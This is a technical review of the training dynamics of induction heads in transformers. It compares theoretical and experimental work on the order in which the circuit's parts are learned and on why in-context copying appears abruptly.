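*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang et al., 2024) proves that a transformer can learn a fixed pattern before an induction rule even when attention has to learn both. The input is a sequence of $L$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the network has to produce two outputs. The first follows a 4-gram rule, which repeats the number two places before the last one. The second follows an induction rule, which averages earlier numbers, with more weight on those whose predecessor matches the last number. The parameter $\alpha^\star$ sets the weight of the 4-gram part relative to the induction part.

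The network has two attention layers and six trainable parameters. The first layer trains to completion, learning to copy the previous number exactly, before the second starts training. In the second layer, one head selects positions by distance and can learn the 4-gram rule, while the other compares contents and can learn the induction rule.

Within a time that doesn't grow with $L$, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps removes at least 99% of the 4-gram loss, while at least 99% of the induction loss remains. The induction part then stays on a plateau for a time of order

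$$\frac{(1+\alpha^\star)^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{(w^\star)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the initial size of the parameters and $w^\star$ determines how sharply the target rule matches. Doubling the length of the sequence doubles this time, and raising $\alpha^\star$ from 1 to 3 quadruples it.

The logarithm arises because a content-based attention score multiplies a key weight by a query weight. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other, so both barely change while they are small. The distance-based head has a single parameter in the same role, and its gradient is of order one from the start. The factor $(1+\alpha^\star)^2 L$ appears because the induction part contributes little to the initial loss. Its target is close to a plain average of $L$ independent numbers, which is usually near zero.

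The first cause cannot explain the delay in the network of Bietti and colleagues, since they fix the query matrices to the identity. It could cause a delay in an ordinary transformer, which trains both factors. The second cause should apply more widely, because any rare or weak copying signal gets a small share of the gradient. The proof does not address the top-down order, however. Its training procedure trains the previous-token step first by design, and the two rules have separate outputs, so their predictions never compete.

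### How the data change the delay

Bietti and colleagues found that models learn in-context copying more slowly when the data has fewer triggers, when fixed triggers are rarer, or when triggers are random instead of fixed. To test the effect of fewer triggers, they compared several triggers with a single one, the most frequent character. The rarer triggers were still fairly common, since they were the sixth to tenth most frequent characters.

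Their recall scores suggest different causes. With few or rare triggers, the output memory learns more slowly because the data contain fewer output tokens to learn from. This agrees with the plateau formula of Wang and colleagues, in which a smaller share of copying means a longer plateau. With random triggers, the delay comes mainly from the key-query matrices. The comparison of matching memories is not quite even, though, because the recall score for fixed triggers covers only those few characters, which makes a high score easier to reach.

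The choice of output tokens in the training data affects what the network can copy. Bietti and colleagues trained one network with uniformly drawn output tokens and another in which each output token came from the trigger's ordinary bigram distribution. The second network was less accurate when a test sequence contained unusual output tokens. The first did well with both usual and unusual output tokens, and its more varied data required little extra training.

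Uniform output tokens also gave better recall in the output and matching memories, while the previous-token memory was about equally good either way. One reason may be that varied output tokens give the output memory more examples of rare characters. Bietti and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that the bigram memory already predicts ordinary successors well, so these tokens contribute little gradient to the rest of the circuit. In an extreme case, if "q" is a trigger and its output token is always "u", the bigram memory can learn the pair completely, and copying can't improve the prediction. The previous-token memory is less sensitive to this because it does the same thing whatever the output token is.

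### Combining global and copied predictions

Once the network can copy, it must combine two predictions because the bigram memory and the output memory both add to the same logits. This is simple with fixed triggers. The bigram memory stores the logarithms of the global probabilities for all non-trigger characters, and the induction head handles the triggers. With random triggers, the network has to use the context to determine whether an "a" is a trigger in the current sequence.

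The best possible judgement follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose "a" is a trigger in 15% of sequences, which is roughly right for a character that makes up 5% of the text when there are three random triggers. Suppose also that "b" has followed "a" every time so far. If "a" is a trigger, the chance that its output token is "b" is $1/65$, and every later repeat is then certain. If "a" is not a trigger, each "a b" has the global probability $\pi = \pi_b(b \mid a)$. After $n$ occurrences, the probability that "a" is a trigger is therefore

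$$\frac{0.15/65}{0.15/65 + 0.85\,\pi^n}.$$

When $\pi$ is 0.001, one occurrence raises this probability to 73%. When $\pi$ is 0.1, it is only 3%, because an ordinary bigram explains the pair well enough. Similarly, the trained network tended to follow the global statistics when the copied character was among the top global predictions.

Wang and Sato derive the logits for a network with hand-set memories, similar to those of Bietti and colleagues but with relative positions. Let $f(v)$ be the number of times that $v$ has followed the current token $q$ in the sequence. If both attention layers focus sharply, then, apart from a small correction when the sequence starts with $q$, the logit of $v$ is

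$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi_b(v \mid q) + \tau_3\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

where $\tau_3$ is the strength of the output memory. A token that has followed $q$ every time gets a bonus of $\tau_3$, which multiplies its odds by $e^{\tau_3}$. At $\tau_3 = 1$, the factor is only 2.7, too little to make a rare successor the top prediction. The global term also needs a lower limit. If a pair never occurs in the training data, the logarithm of its probability is minus infinity, and no amount of copying could overcome it. Wang and Sato therefore replace zero probabilities with a small positive number.

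The table compares this formula with the best prediction under the assumptions above. With strength $\tau_3 = 8$, the two are nearly equal in the first row after one occurrence.

| Global probability of "b" after "a" | Best prediction of "b" after one "a b" | Best prediction after three | Logit formula, $\tau_3 = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

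After one occurrence of "a", the formula greatly overestimates the chance that a common successor will repeat. It adds the same bonus in every row, even though a common successor is weaker evidence that "a" is a trigger. The bonus also depends only on each successor's share of the occurrences, so three occurrences with the same successor count no more than one. If "a" has had two different successors, it cannot be a trigger, but the formula still divides the bonus between them.

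Wang and Sato tested the formula's predictions on a two-layer network trained on pairs of capitals and countries, such as "Tokyo Japan". They gave it prompts in which a capital was followed several times by one wrong word and several times by another. Across 1,000 prompts, the network predicted the first word more often as its share grew, and the preference switched when the two counts were nearly equal. Near that point, the network also gave the global answer more often, as the formula predicts, because each wrong word gets only half the bonus. But global answers also became more common when one word accounted for nearly all the occurrences, where the formula predicts fewer of them because the bonus is largest.

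Bietti and colleagues observed that the output memory's recall score and the bigram memory's KL divergence both got slightly worse late in joint training, after improving early on. This may be because a trained network can improve on the hand-set memories. The bigram memory comes after the second attention layer, so its input includes the copied prediction as well as the current character. They suggest that the bigram memory begins to use this extra information to select between the two predictions, which moves both matrices away from their original targets.

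In their simplified network, this correction can only be crude because $W_F$ is linear. It can strengthen or weaken a copied "e" in general, but it cannot treat "e" differently depending on whether it followed "h" or "q". When triggers are random, the true bigram distribution is also only an approximate target for $W_F$. Before copying works, the best table for predicting from the current character alone, if that character is a trigger in 15% of sequences, is about 85% the true bigram distribution and 15% a uniform one. The KL divergence of this mixture from the true distribution can be as high as 0.16. The divergence can therefore get slightly worse late in training while predictions improve.

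## Whether other proofs and experiments find the same order

Theorem 3 assumes the top-down order, and the experiments of Bietti and colleagues support that order less firmly for the two key-query matrices than for the output memory. Other researchers have since analysed or trained similar circuits, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that matching appears before the previous-token step, some find the reverse, and some find that both appear together. These results conflict partly because the researchers define "first" differently.

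### What "learned first" can mean

By the recall score, a matrix has learned its pairs once it ranks the right outputs highest, even by a small margin. Many proofs instead track a single coefficient and record when it passes a threshold such as 1/2. Interventions measure which parts have to work before the rest can lower the loss. Some proofs use an algorithm that finishes training one layer before it starts the next, so the order of those layers is an assumption of the proof.

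These definitions can disagree about a single training run. Suppose that the matching memory ranks every character correctly, but by a margin of only 0.1, while the previous-token memory ranks half of the positions correctly, by a margin of 8. The matching memory is ahead on recall, but the previous-token memory is ahead if the test is whether a coefficient has reached 1. Neither has much effect on the loss yet, because a margin of 0.1 barely changes where the second-layer head attends.

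### A network that reduces to three numbers

Muşat and colleagues let all parts of the circuit train at the same time, so the order in their theorem is a result and not an assumption. Each sequence consists of $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the network has to output that item's label. (In this section, $N$ is the number of pairs and not the size of the vocabulary.) Items and labels are random vectors with $D$ entries. Each label has the same positional embedding as its item, but with the two halves swapped, which gives the first layer a way to connect them. The positional embeddings are new in every sequence, so the network can't memorise positions.

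The network has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so that different kinds of information never overlap. The network has $28D^2$ trainable weights, or 28,672 for $D = 32$, but the paper's first theorem shows that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace for any $D$ and $N$. The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step follows the population gradient, and that the data distribution is isotropic, meaning that rotating the vectors doesn't change it.

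The proof is a symmetry argument. Rotating all items and labels by the same matrix $E$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. The rotation turns a block $G$ of the gradient, which links items and labels to each other, into $E^\top G E$. Only multiples of the identity matrix are unchanged by every rotation, so each such block has one free number. For positional embeddings, the block can also include a multiple of the half-swapping matrix. A block that links contents to positions must be zero, because flipping the sign of all positional embeddings would flip its sign. This leaves 3 free numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

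In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and these three form an induction head:

- The output coefficient $\gamma$ turns the token that the second layer retrieves into the prediction.
- The matching coefficient $\beta$ makes the final item attend to positions into which the first layer has copied the same item.
- The previous-token coefficient $\alpha$ makes each label attend to its own item.

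When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three dimensions and held the other 16 at zero, the loss followed nearly the same curve and fell slightly sooner. The subspace result is proven, but the claim that three dimensions are enough rests on these runs.

### The order of the three coefficients

Their second theorem concerns the three-number network. It says that $\gamma$ passes 1/2 first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$, after times of order $N$, $N^2$ and $N^2$. The proof makes several assumptions:

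- Only the three coefficients can learn, and all of them start at zero.
- Training follows the exact gradient in continuous time.
- All items, labels and positional embeddings have length one and are orthogonal, which requires $D \ge 2N$.
- The final item always comes from the last pair.

The proof also uses an attention mask that stops positions from attending to themselves. Fixing the queried pair at the end weakens the signal, because the last label shares the first layer's uniform average with the most other tokens. The network still needs an induction head, since it has no stable position to attend to.

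With these assumptions, two attention weights describe the whole network. The last label gives its own item the weight $w$, and the final item gives the correct label the weight $a$:

$$w = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}, \qquad a = \frac{e^{\beta w}}{e^{\beta w} + 2N - 1}.$$

The output is $\gamma$ times the average that the second layer retrieves, and the loss is the squared distance to the correct label. For large $N$ and moderate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the gradients simplify to

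$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\, \frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

The learning signals are the same as in Theorem 3. The correct label has a weight of $1/(2N)$ in the uniform average, and the output coefficient passes 1/2 at time about $0.69N$. The first layer's copy of the item has a similarly small weight, and the second layer dilutes its effect by another factor of this size, so the matching coefficient takes time of order $N^2$.

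The equations also have the dependencies that the freezing experiment suggested. The rate of $\beta$ is proportional to $\gamma$, and the rate of $\alpha$ to both $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In ordinary gradient descent from zero, the first step therefore changes only $\gamma$, the second also changes $\beta$, and the third also changes $\alpha$. Theorem 3 imposes this order, but here it arises with all three free to change. Because the inputs are orthogonal, any positive coefficient ranks every pair correctly. The three recall scores would thus reach 100% after one, two and three steps respectively, long before the network could solve the task.

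### How the threshold affects the order

The last of the three equations implies $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$. The matching coefficient $\beta$ is therefore larger than $\alpha$ only while $\beta$ is below 2, and a high enough threshold reverses the order in which they reach it. The table gives the times derived from the equations for very large $N$.

| Threshold | Matching coefficient passes it at | Previous-token coefficient passes it at |
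|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.20\,N^2$ | $0.87\,N^2$ |
| 0.5 | $0.96\,N^2$ | $1.71\,N^2$ |
| 2 | $2.39\,N^2$ | $2.39\,N^2$ |
| 3 | $2.50\,N^2$ | $2.47\,N^2$ |

Muşat and colleagues prove their theorem for a threshold of 0.5, but when they plot measured times they use 0.1 for these two coefficients to make the separation easier to see. The lower threshold raises the ratio between the two times from about 1.8 to about 4.3. The output coefficient passes any threshold below 1 in a time proportional to $N$, so for long sequences it always does so well before the other two.

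Matching starts to grow before the previous-token coefficient, whatever the threshold. But saying that one "emerges" before the other suggests more than this, and equal values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't represent equal progress because the two have different functions.

Muşat and colleagues define in-context learning as present once all three coefficients exceed 1/2, but the head still barely works at that point. With $N = 16$, the final item gives the correct label about 3.3% of its attention, compared with 3.1% under uniform attention. The loss has fallen only from about 0.969 to 0.965, where a perfect prediction would score zero. The quadratic growth with $N$ should still hold for a working head, because in the simplified equations both coefficients shoot up as the time approaches about $2.5N^2$.

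### Attention scores that rise together

The evidence from attention patterns is different. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) trains transformers on sequences of random Gaussian vectors. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the network has to predict a linear function of the vector right after that earlier one. There are no fixed pairs to memorise, and the network can identify the matching vector only by its correlation with the last one.

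Gonon and colleagues tracked one attention score for previous-token heads and another for induction heads. Both stayed near the level of random attention during the initial plateau, then jumped to nearly 1 exactly when the loss dropped. They varied the architecture, the depth from 2 to 32 layers, and the context length up to 1,024. Some settings changed the timing or sharpness of the jump, and some runs failed, but the two scores rose together in every network that solved the task.

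The three-coefficient network would produce almost the same curves, so this is weak evidence against any order. Integrating the network's full equations numerically for $N = 16$ gives roughly the following times.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Matching coefficient passes 0.5 | 260 |
| Previous-token coefficient passes 0.5 | 450 |
| First-layer attention to the correct item passes 50% | 620 |
| Second-layer attention to the correct label passes 50% | 630 |

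The coefficients pass their threshold at very different times, but the attention weights rise almost together, with the first layer's slightly ahead. Because of the softmax, the early growth of both coefficients barely shows in the attention weights, and the second layer's attention also depends on the first layer's marks. A simultaneous rise in attention scores is therefore as compatible with the top-down order as with matrices that learn at the same time, so the experiment doesn't favour either account. It does show that in standard transformers the two heads start to work at about the same time, even if one of the underlying matrices began learning earlier.

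### Proofs that train the previous-token step first

In some proofs, training builds the two key-query matrices in the opposite order. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) study sequences in which each token depends on one earlier token, its parent. The parents' positions are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities are new each time. If the parent is always the previous token, each sequence is a Markov chain, and the best strategy is an induction head that averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

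Nichani and colleagues use a training algorithm with two stages. It first trains the attention scores of the first layer while the matching matrix stays fixed, then freezes the first layer and trains the matching matrix. The output step is fixed throughout and copies whatever the second layer retrieves. They prove that with this schedule the first layer learns to attend to the parents, and the final loss approaches the minimum as the sequences get longer. Because the algorithm sets the order, the proof doesn't establish which layer would learn first if both could learn at the same time.

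The first stage succeeds because the matching matrix doesn't start at zero. It starts at $\beta_0 I$, a small multiple of the identity, so it already links every token to itself. For sequences of length $T$ with $S$ different tokens, the descent direction for the scores $A_i$ that position $i$ gives to earlier positions is approximately

$$-\nabla_{A_i} L \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, J\, g_i ,$$

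where $J$ is the derivative of the softmax and the entry $g_{ij}$ measures how well the token at position $j$ predicts the token at position $i$.

To see where $g_{ij}$ comes from, suppose the current token is "a". If position $i$ attends more to position $j$, then $i$ gets a higher score in the second layer whenever the token at $j$ is "a". This improves the prediction to the extent that the token at $i$ typically follows "a". In a Markov chain, earlier tokens influence the present one only through the previous token, so the previous token is the best predictor and gets the largest gradient. Nichani and colleagues make this precise with the data processing inequality, the theorem that information about a variable can't increase along a chain.

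For a two-token chain that stays on the same token with probability 0.8, $g$ is 0.36 for the previous position, 0.22 for two positions back and 0.13 for three. If the chain stays with probability 0.2, the value for two positions back becomes −0.22 and the other two are unchanged. Averaged over both kinds of sequence, $g$ is zero for two positions back and still 0.36 and 0.13 for the other two.

The factor $\beta_0$ multiplies the whole gradient, so the first stage would learn nothing if the matching matrix started at zero. The same is true in the equations of Muşat and colleagues, where the rate of $\alpha$ contains $\beta$. In both proofs, the previous-token step needs some matching to learn from, but training has to produce that matching in Muşat and colleagues' network, while here it is present from the start.

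*What One Cannot, Two Can* uses a similar two-stage procedure for Markov chains, with relative positions and a feed-forward block between the attention layers. Gradient descent first trains one number for each distance back that the first layer can attend to. These numbers are then frozen, and gradient descent trains a single number that sets the matching strength. The values and the output step are fixed, and the proof assumes that the feed-forward block already computes what it should. As before, the matching strength can't start at zero, because it multiplies everything the first layer contributes.

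Muşat and colleagues mention two more studies of staged, layer-by-layer training: *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024), by Chen, Sheen, Wang and Yang, and *How Transformers Get Rich*. Stages are evidence for a natural order only if every part could have learned from the start. The training schedule in *How Transformers Get Rich* doesn't allow this.

### Matching first in a simpler network

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) also train on Markov chains with new transition probabilities in every sequence, but they let both attention layers learn at once. Their theory uses a minimal network without a softmax. A matrix $W_k$ does the matching, and a vector $v$ holds one weight for each distance the first layer can look back. Copying is built in, so the network has no output matrix to train.

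All entries of $W_k$ start out equal, and so do all entries of $v$. After one gradient step on chains with two tokens, $W_k$ favours links from each token to itself, but the change in $v$ is unhelpful because it mostly strengthens attention to the current position. The weight for the previous position becomes the largest only after the second step. While the entries of $W_k$ are equal, every token gets the same score, so the first layer gains nothing by copying one token instead of another.

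During this second phase, Edelman and colleagues noticed that the first layer also strengthens attention to other positions an odd number of steps back, such as three or five, although only the immediately preceding position is useful. The two-token example above suggests that this happens because, when some chains tend to repeat tokens and others tend to alternate, the signals for odd distances add up while those for even distances cancel. The same pattern appeared in full transformers shortly before the induction head formed.

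Edelman and colleagues made similar observations in two-layer transformers, but they describe the evidence for matching first as less clear there than in the minimal network. Their proof that two steps are enough to reach the full solution also depends on specially chosen data, because the second step uses the transition probabilities that carry the most information about the right distance.

| Analysis | Output step | Matching at the start | Order found | What sets the order |
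|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues, Theorem 3 | learned | zero | output, matching, previous token | the procedure |
| Muşat and colleagues | learned | zero | output, matching, previous token | the gradients |
| Edelman and colleagues | built in | equal for all pairs | matching, previous token | the gradients |
| Nichani and colleagues | built in | small identity | previous token, matching | the procedure |
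| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | built in | multiple of the identity | previous token, matching | the procedure |

The last three rows are not evidence for or against an early output memory, because copying works from the start in these networks. The rows partly conflict on the order of the two key-query matrices. A network can learn the previous-token step before it improves its matching, so the top-down order is not the only route to an induction head. But no row shows this happening when both matrices are free to learn.

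Giving matching a small head start would probably not reverse the order in joint training. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, the previous-token coefficient $\alpha$ grows $\beta$ times as fast as the matching coefficient $\beta$. If $\beta$ started at 0.1, $\alpha$ would initially grow a tenth as fast as $\beta$, and it would grow faster only once $\beta$ exceeded 1. Nichani and colleagues avoid this by holding the matching matrix fixed. Their sequences are also much longer than the alphabet, but that is unlikely to explain the different order, since the minimal network of Edelman and colleagues learned matching first with an alphabet of only two tokens.

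### Copying before the right place to look

A partly trained network's predictions also give evidence about the order, mostly about the output step. The full transformers of Edelman and colleagues went through three phases. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted each token in proportion to its frequency in the current sequence, and finally in proportion to how often it had followed the current token in that sequence. In the second phase, if 60% of the tokens so far were "b", the network gave "b" a probability of about 60% whatever the current token was. The last two phases use statistics of the current sequence, whereas a bigram memory stores global bigrams. With three-token patterns and three heads per layer, the networks went through another phase of the same kind.

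The middle phase matches what we would expect from a network that can copy but attends to everything equally. The image classifier in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reached a similar plateau. It learned to copy labels from the context before it learned which one to copy. Early in training, it gave about equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, which yields 50% accuracy instead of the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels.

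Both plateaus are consistent with an early output memory, but they don't show which matrix is responsible. The cutting experiment described earlier shows that first-layer heads contributed directly to the predictions at this stage, so some of the early copying may have bypassed the second layer. A recall score for the second-layer output matrix could distinguish the two possibilities.

The middle phase is also not a necessary step. Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that a token's frequency no longer helped to predict the next token. Transformers trained on these data learned the induction head faster, even when tested on the original distribution, and had no long plateau. The minimal network can represent the middle phase's solution and learned matching first, but it also spent little or no time in that phase. The order of the phases is therefore separate from the order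 in which the matrices are learned.

### Parts that learn in isolation

Clamping supplies some parts of the circuit in finished form, which can isolate how each remaining part learns. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the circuit into the first layer, matching and copying, which correspond roughly to the three memories of Bietti and colleagues. In a network with one active second-layer head, the drop in the loss took about 200,000 iterations. Supplying the whole first layer shortened it to about 75,000, and supplying copying shortened it to about 50,000. Supplying only the first layer's correct attention pattern barely changed the loss curve, because the layer still had to learn to pass on the previous token in a usable form.

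The data determined which part was slow to learn. With more image classes, matching took longer to learn on its own, but copying did not. With more labels, copying took much longer to learn, but matching did not. Either change delayed the full induction head. The result with more labels agrees with the top-down order, because a slow output step would delay everything that depends on it. But the full circuit would also form late if its parts were learned in parallel and copying finished last.

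How quickly a part learns alone is an unreliable guide to when it learns alongside others. The same experiments compared the eight second-layer heads by training the network with only one of them active at a time. The fastest head was also the first to emerge when all eight trained together. But the second head to emerge was the third slowest on its own, possibly because the first head changed what the second could usefully learn. Although this comparison is between heads that do the same job, not between parts of one circuit, it is a reason for caution about what the freezing experiment implies for the order in which the two key-query matrices learn.

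## Why the copying ability appears suddenly

Theorem 3 explains the order of learning but not its timing. In real training runs, copying barely improves for a long time and then becomes nearly perfect within a small fraction of the run. Researchers have proposed that the gradients of the circuit's parts multiply one another, that training stalls at simpler solutions, and that copying requires a minimum amount of data.

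### Three factors that multiply

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a network of two attention layers and a small classifier on sequences of eight items with their labels, followed by another item from one of the same classes. The network had to output the last item's label from 32 possible labels. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to pick any of the eight labels in the sequence, which raises the chance of being right from 1/32 to 1/8. Accuracy then jumped to 100%, and first-layer attention to the previous token and second-layer attention to the correct label both appeared at the same time.

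Reddy reproduces this curve with three numbers. In the letters used above for the network of Muşat and colleagues, $\gamma$ is the strength of the output step, $\beta$ of matching and $\alpha$ of the previous-token step. For $N$ pairs in the sequence, a label gives its own item the attention weight $w$, and the final item gives the correct label the attention score $y$:

$$w = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + N}, \qquad y = \beta w .$$

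With $M$ possible labels, the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right), \qquad z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma .$$

Here $z$ is the lead of the correct logit over the other labels in the sequence, and $z'$ is its lead over the labels that do not occur there. The three numbers are nested: $\alpha$ matters only through $\beta$, and $\beta$ only through $\gamma$. If $S$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $y$ rises, gradient descent gives

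$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = S\,w, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = S\,\beta\,w(1-w),$$

and while attention is nearly uniform, $S \approx 0.054\,\gamma$ for $N = 8$ and $M = 32$.

All three numbers start at zero, so at first only $\gamma$ moves, at a rate of $(M-N)/(M(2N+1)) \approx 0.044$. When $\gamma$ has reached 1 and $\beta$ is about 0.1, the rates are 0.043 for $\gamma$, 0.006 for $\beta$ and 0.0005 for $\alpha$. Much later, at $\gamma = 5.1$, $\beta = 3.3$ and $\alpha = 3.0$, the rates are 0.32, 0.73 and 0.67. Matching ($\beta$) is then growing about 120 times as fast as at the earlier point, and the previous-token step ($\alpha$) more than 1,000 times as fast. Integrating the equations numerically gives roughly the following course.

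| Time | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6% | 3.4 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 7% | 3.3 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 8% | 3.2 |
| 95 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 76% | 0.3 |

Most of the improvement happens in the last twentieth of the time, although the data and learning rate do not change. The clamping experiments are consistent with this, since supplying one fully formed factor made the others form sooner.

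The model also implies that the plateau lasts longer for longer sequences, because uniform attention gives the correct label a smaller weight. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured this on a similar recall task. The plateau's length grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. The exponent for the number of pairs is close to the 2 in the $N^2$ scaling that Muşat and colleagues derive.

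### What the slow phase contributes

Reddy tested whether the network needs the slow phase by removing it. The experiment used only eight labels, so every sequence contained all of them and picking a label from the sequence was no better than guessing. Only two of six runs then learned to copy, and the other four drifted slowly towards a worse solution.

The reduced model explains the split. For $M = N$ the starting rate of $\gamma$ is zero, so all three gradients are zero at the origin. Near the origin, the lead $z$ is proportional to $\beta\gamma$, which is positive when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have the same sign. If both are negative, the output step lowers the logits of the labels that the head attends to, and the head attends less to the correct label. This reduces the loss a little but leads away from copying. When there are more labels than pairs, $\gamma$ increases during the slow phase,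 before $\beta$ has moved, so training follows the positive branch, which leads to copying.

In a network that ties its input and output embeddings, the output step may work from the start. Reddy notes that this could make the slow phase unnecessary.

Edelman and colleagues found the opposite effect in their Markov-chain task, where transformers learned the induction head faster once token frequencies were no longer useful. An easy partial solution may therefore help by training the output step and hinder by reducing the errors that would drive further learning. Which effect is larger could depend on whether the output step has another signal to learn from, but neither experiment tested this.

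### Simpler solutions with almost no gradient

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) prove a theorem about the hindering effect. They generate each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous $n-1$ tokens and change from one sequence to the next. A $k$-gram solution uses only the last $k-1$ tokens, finding where they occurred earlier in the sequence and counting what followed. For $k=1$ it predicts from token frequencies alone, and for $k=2$ it does what an induction head does.

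An example shows why training can stall at the two-gram solution. Suppose "b" follows "a" with probability 0.9 if the token before "a" was "x" and 0.5 if it was "y", and both cases are equally common. The two-gram solution always predicts 0.7, which is 0.2 too low in the first case and 0.2 too high in the second. A small change to the weights that affects both cases equally therefore does not improve the predictions on average.

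To treat the cases differently, the network needs a first-layer head that fetches the token before "a" and a second layer that compares it. Both are switched off in the solution that Varre and colleagues construct. Turning on only one has no effect, so neither has a gradient. Their effect is again a product of factors, but here training stalls at a simpler working solution instead of at the start.

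For sequences of length $T$ and attention scores of size $c$, they show that the gradient at the $k$-gram solution has a norm of

$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[O\!\left(\lVert p_k - \hat p_k \rVert^2\right)\right] + O\!\left(T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}\right).$$

Here $p_k$ is the true next-token distribution given the last $k-1$ tokens, and $\hat p_k$ is the estimate from counts in the sequence. The second term comes from the softmax, which leaves some attention on non-matching positions when $c$ is finite. Both terms vanish as $T$ and $c$ go to infinity together, so the paper calls these solutions near-stationary.

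The paper's exponential rate for the first term looks too optimistic. The mean squared error of a frequency estimated from $T$ observations normally falls only as $1/T$. With $c$ proportional to $T$, the gradient would then shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The gradient would still tend to zero, but the theorem guarantees little for short sequences.

The experiments used short sequences of 32 tokens from an alphabet of five, and the plateaus still appeared. In a three-gram task, the two first-layer heads began with uniform attention. On the next plateau both attended to the previous token, and finally one of them moved to the token before that. In a four-gram task, the test loss plateaued at the losses of the simpler counting solutions. So training does come close to these solutions. The theorem doesn't cover how long it stays there, and Varre and colleagues attribute the escape to curvature or gradient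 noise without analysing either.

The theorem does not carry over directly to the trigger-output task. A network that has learned the global bigrams perfectly but has an empty output memory is not at a stationary point, because the output memory, and then the matching memory, can already learn from uniform attention. In that network, learning is slow on the plateau but does not stop.

### A threshold in the amount of data

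In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ask which attention pattern best balances fitting the training data against keeping the weights small. Their theory covers only the first layer of the circuit. In their setup, a single attention layer receives random tokens and must output, at every position, the token before it.

The theory assigns each attention pattern a probability, given $P$ training sequences. For softmax attention, the relevant patterns differ only in the gap between the attention score of the previous position and that of any other position. The preference for small weights adds a penalty that grows with the square of this gap, while the data provide a gain that grows with $P$. In a sequence of 25 tokens, a gap of 1 raises the attention on the previous token only from 4% to 10%, while a gap of 5 raises it to 86%. The gain therefore stays small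 at first and then rises steeply as the gap widens, so there can be two separate optima, one with nearly uniform attention and one with clear copying.

As the number of sequences $P$ grows, the copying optimum becomes better than the other, and the most probable pattern jumps to it. This jump is a first-order phase transition. It happens at about 300 sequences in the main example, and the predicted threshold is of order $L \ln^2 L$ for sequences of length $L$. If a linear function replaces the softmax, the network first learns to average over the whole sequence and then shifts gradually to the previous token.

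Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with a noisy version of gradient descent that samples from the predicted distribution. Both methods reproduced the jump for softmax attention, and the predicted threshold matched the measured one across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. For linear attention, they reported only the Adam runs that reached the best optimum.

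This is good evidence for a data threshold, but it compares separate networks, each trained until it settles, across training sets of different sizes. It does not show what causes a sudden drop during a single run, particularly when every batch is new, as in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues. The paper's claim that softmax attention shows no warning signs before copying appears is similarly limited to networks trained on slightly too little data. Within a single run, recall scores can rise well before accuracy does. The theory also leaves out the second layer, so it cannot include the dependence between layers that causes the delay in Reddy's model.

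### Evenly spread training samples

A more mundane explanation would be that the training data just before the jump are unusual. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* on Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions to estimate how giving one training sample slightly more weight would change how strongly a particular induction head raises the logit of the token it should copy.

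The most influential tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, and many of them were highly repetitive, such as XML or LaTeX code. When the model was retrained, removing the influential samples delayed the head's formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. Even without the influential samples, the head eventually reached a similar strength.

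By contrast, influential samples were spread evenly across training time in the smallest model. Chen, Luo and Pan divided steps 1,000 to 1,999 into intervals of 100 steps and found similar numbers in each, although the head's induction score rose sharply over these steps. Samples from early, middle and late intervals also worked equally well when inserted into steps 1,400 to 1,500.

The even spread is weaker evidence than it seems. The published algorithm scores all samples with one set of model parameters, and Pythia's training data are shuffled, so influential samples would be spread evenly whatever happens inside the network. The window also starts only when the score begins to leave its initial level, so it omits most of the plateau. The result does rule out a sudden supply of unusual data as the trigger.

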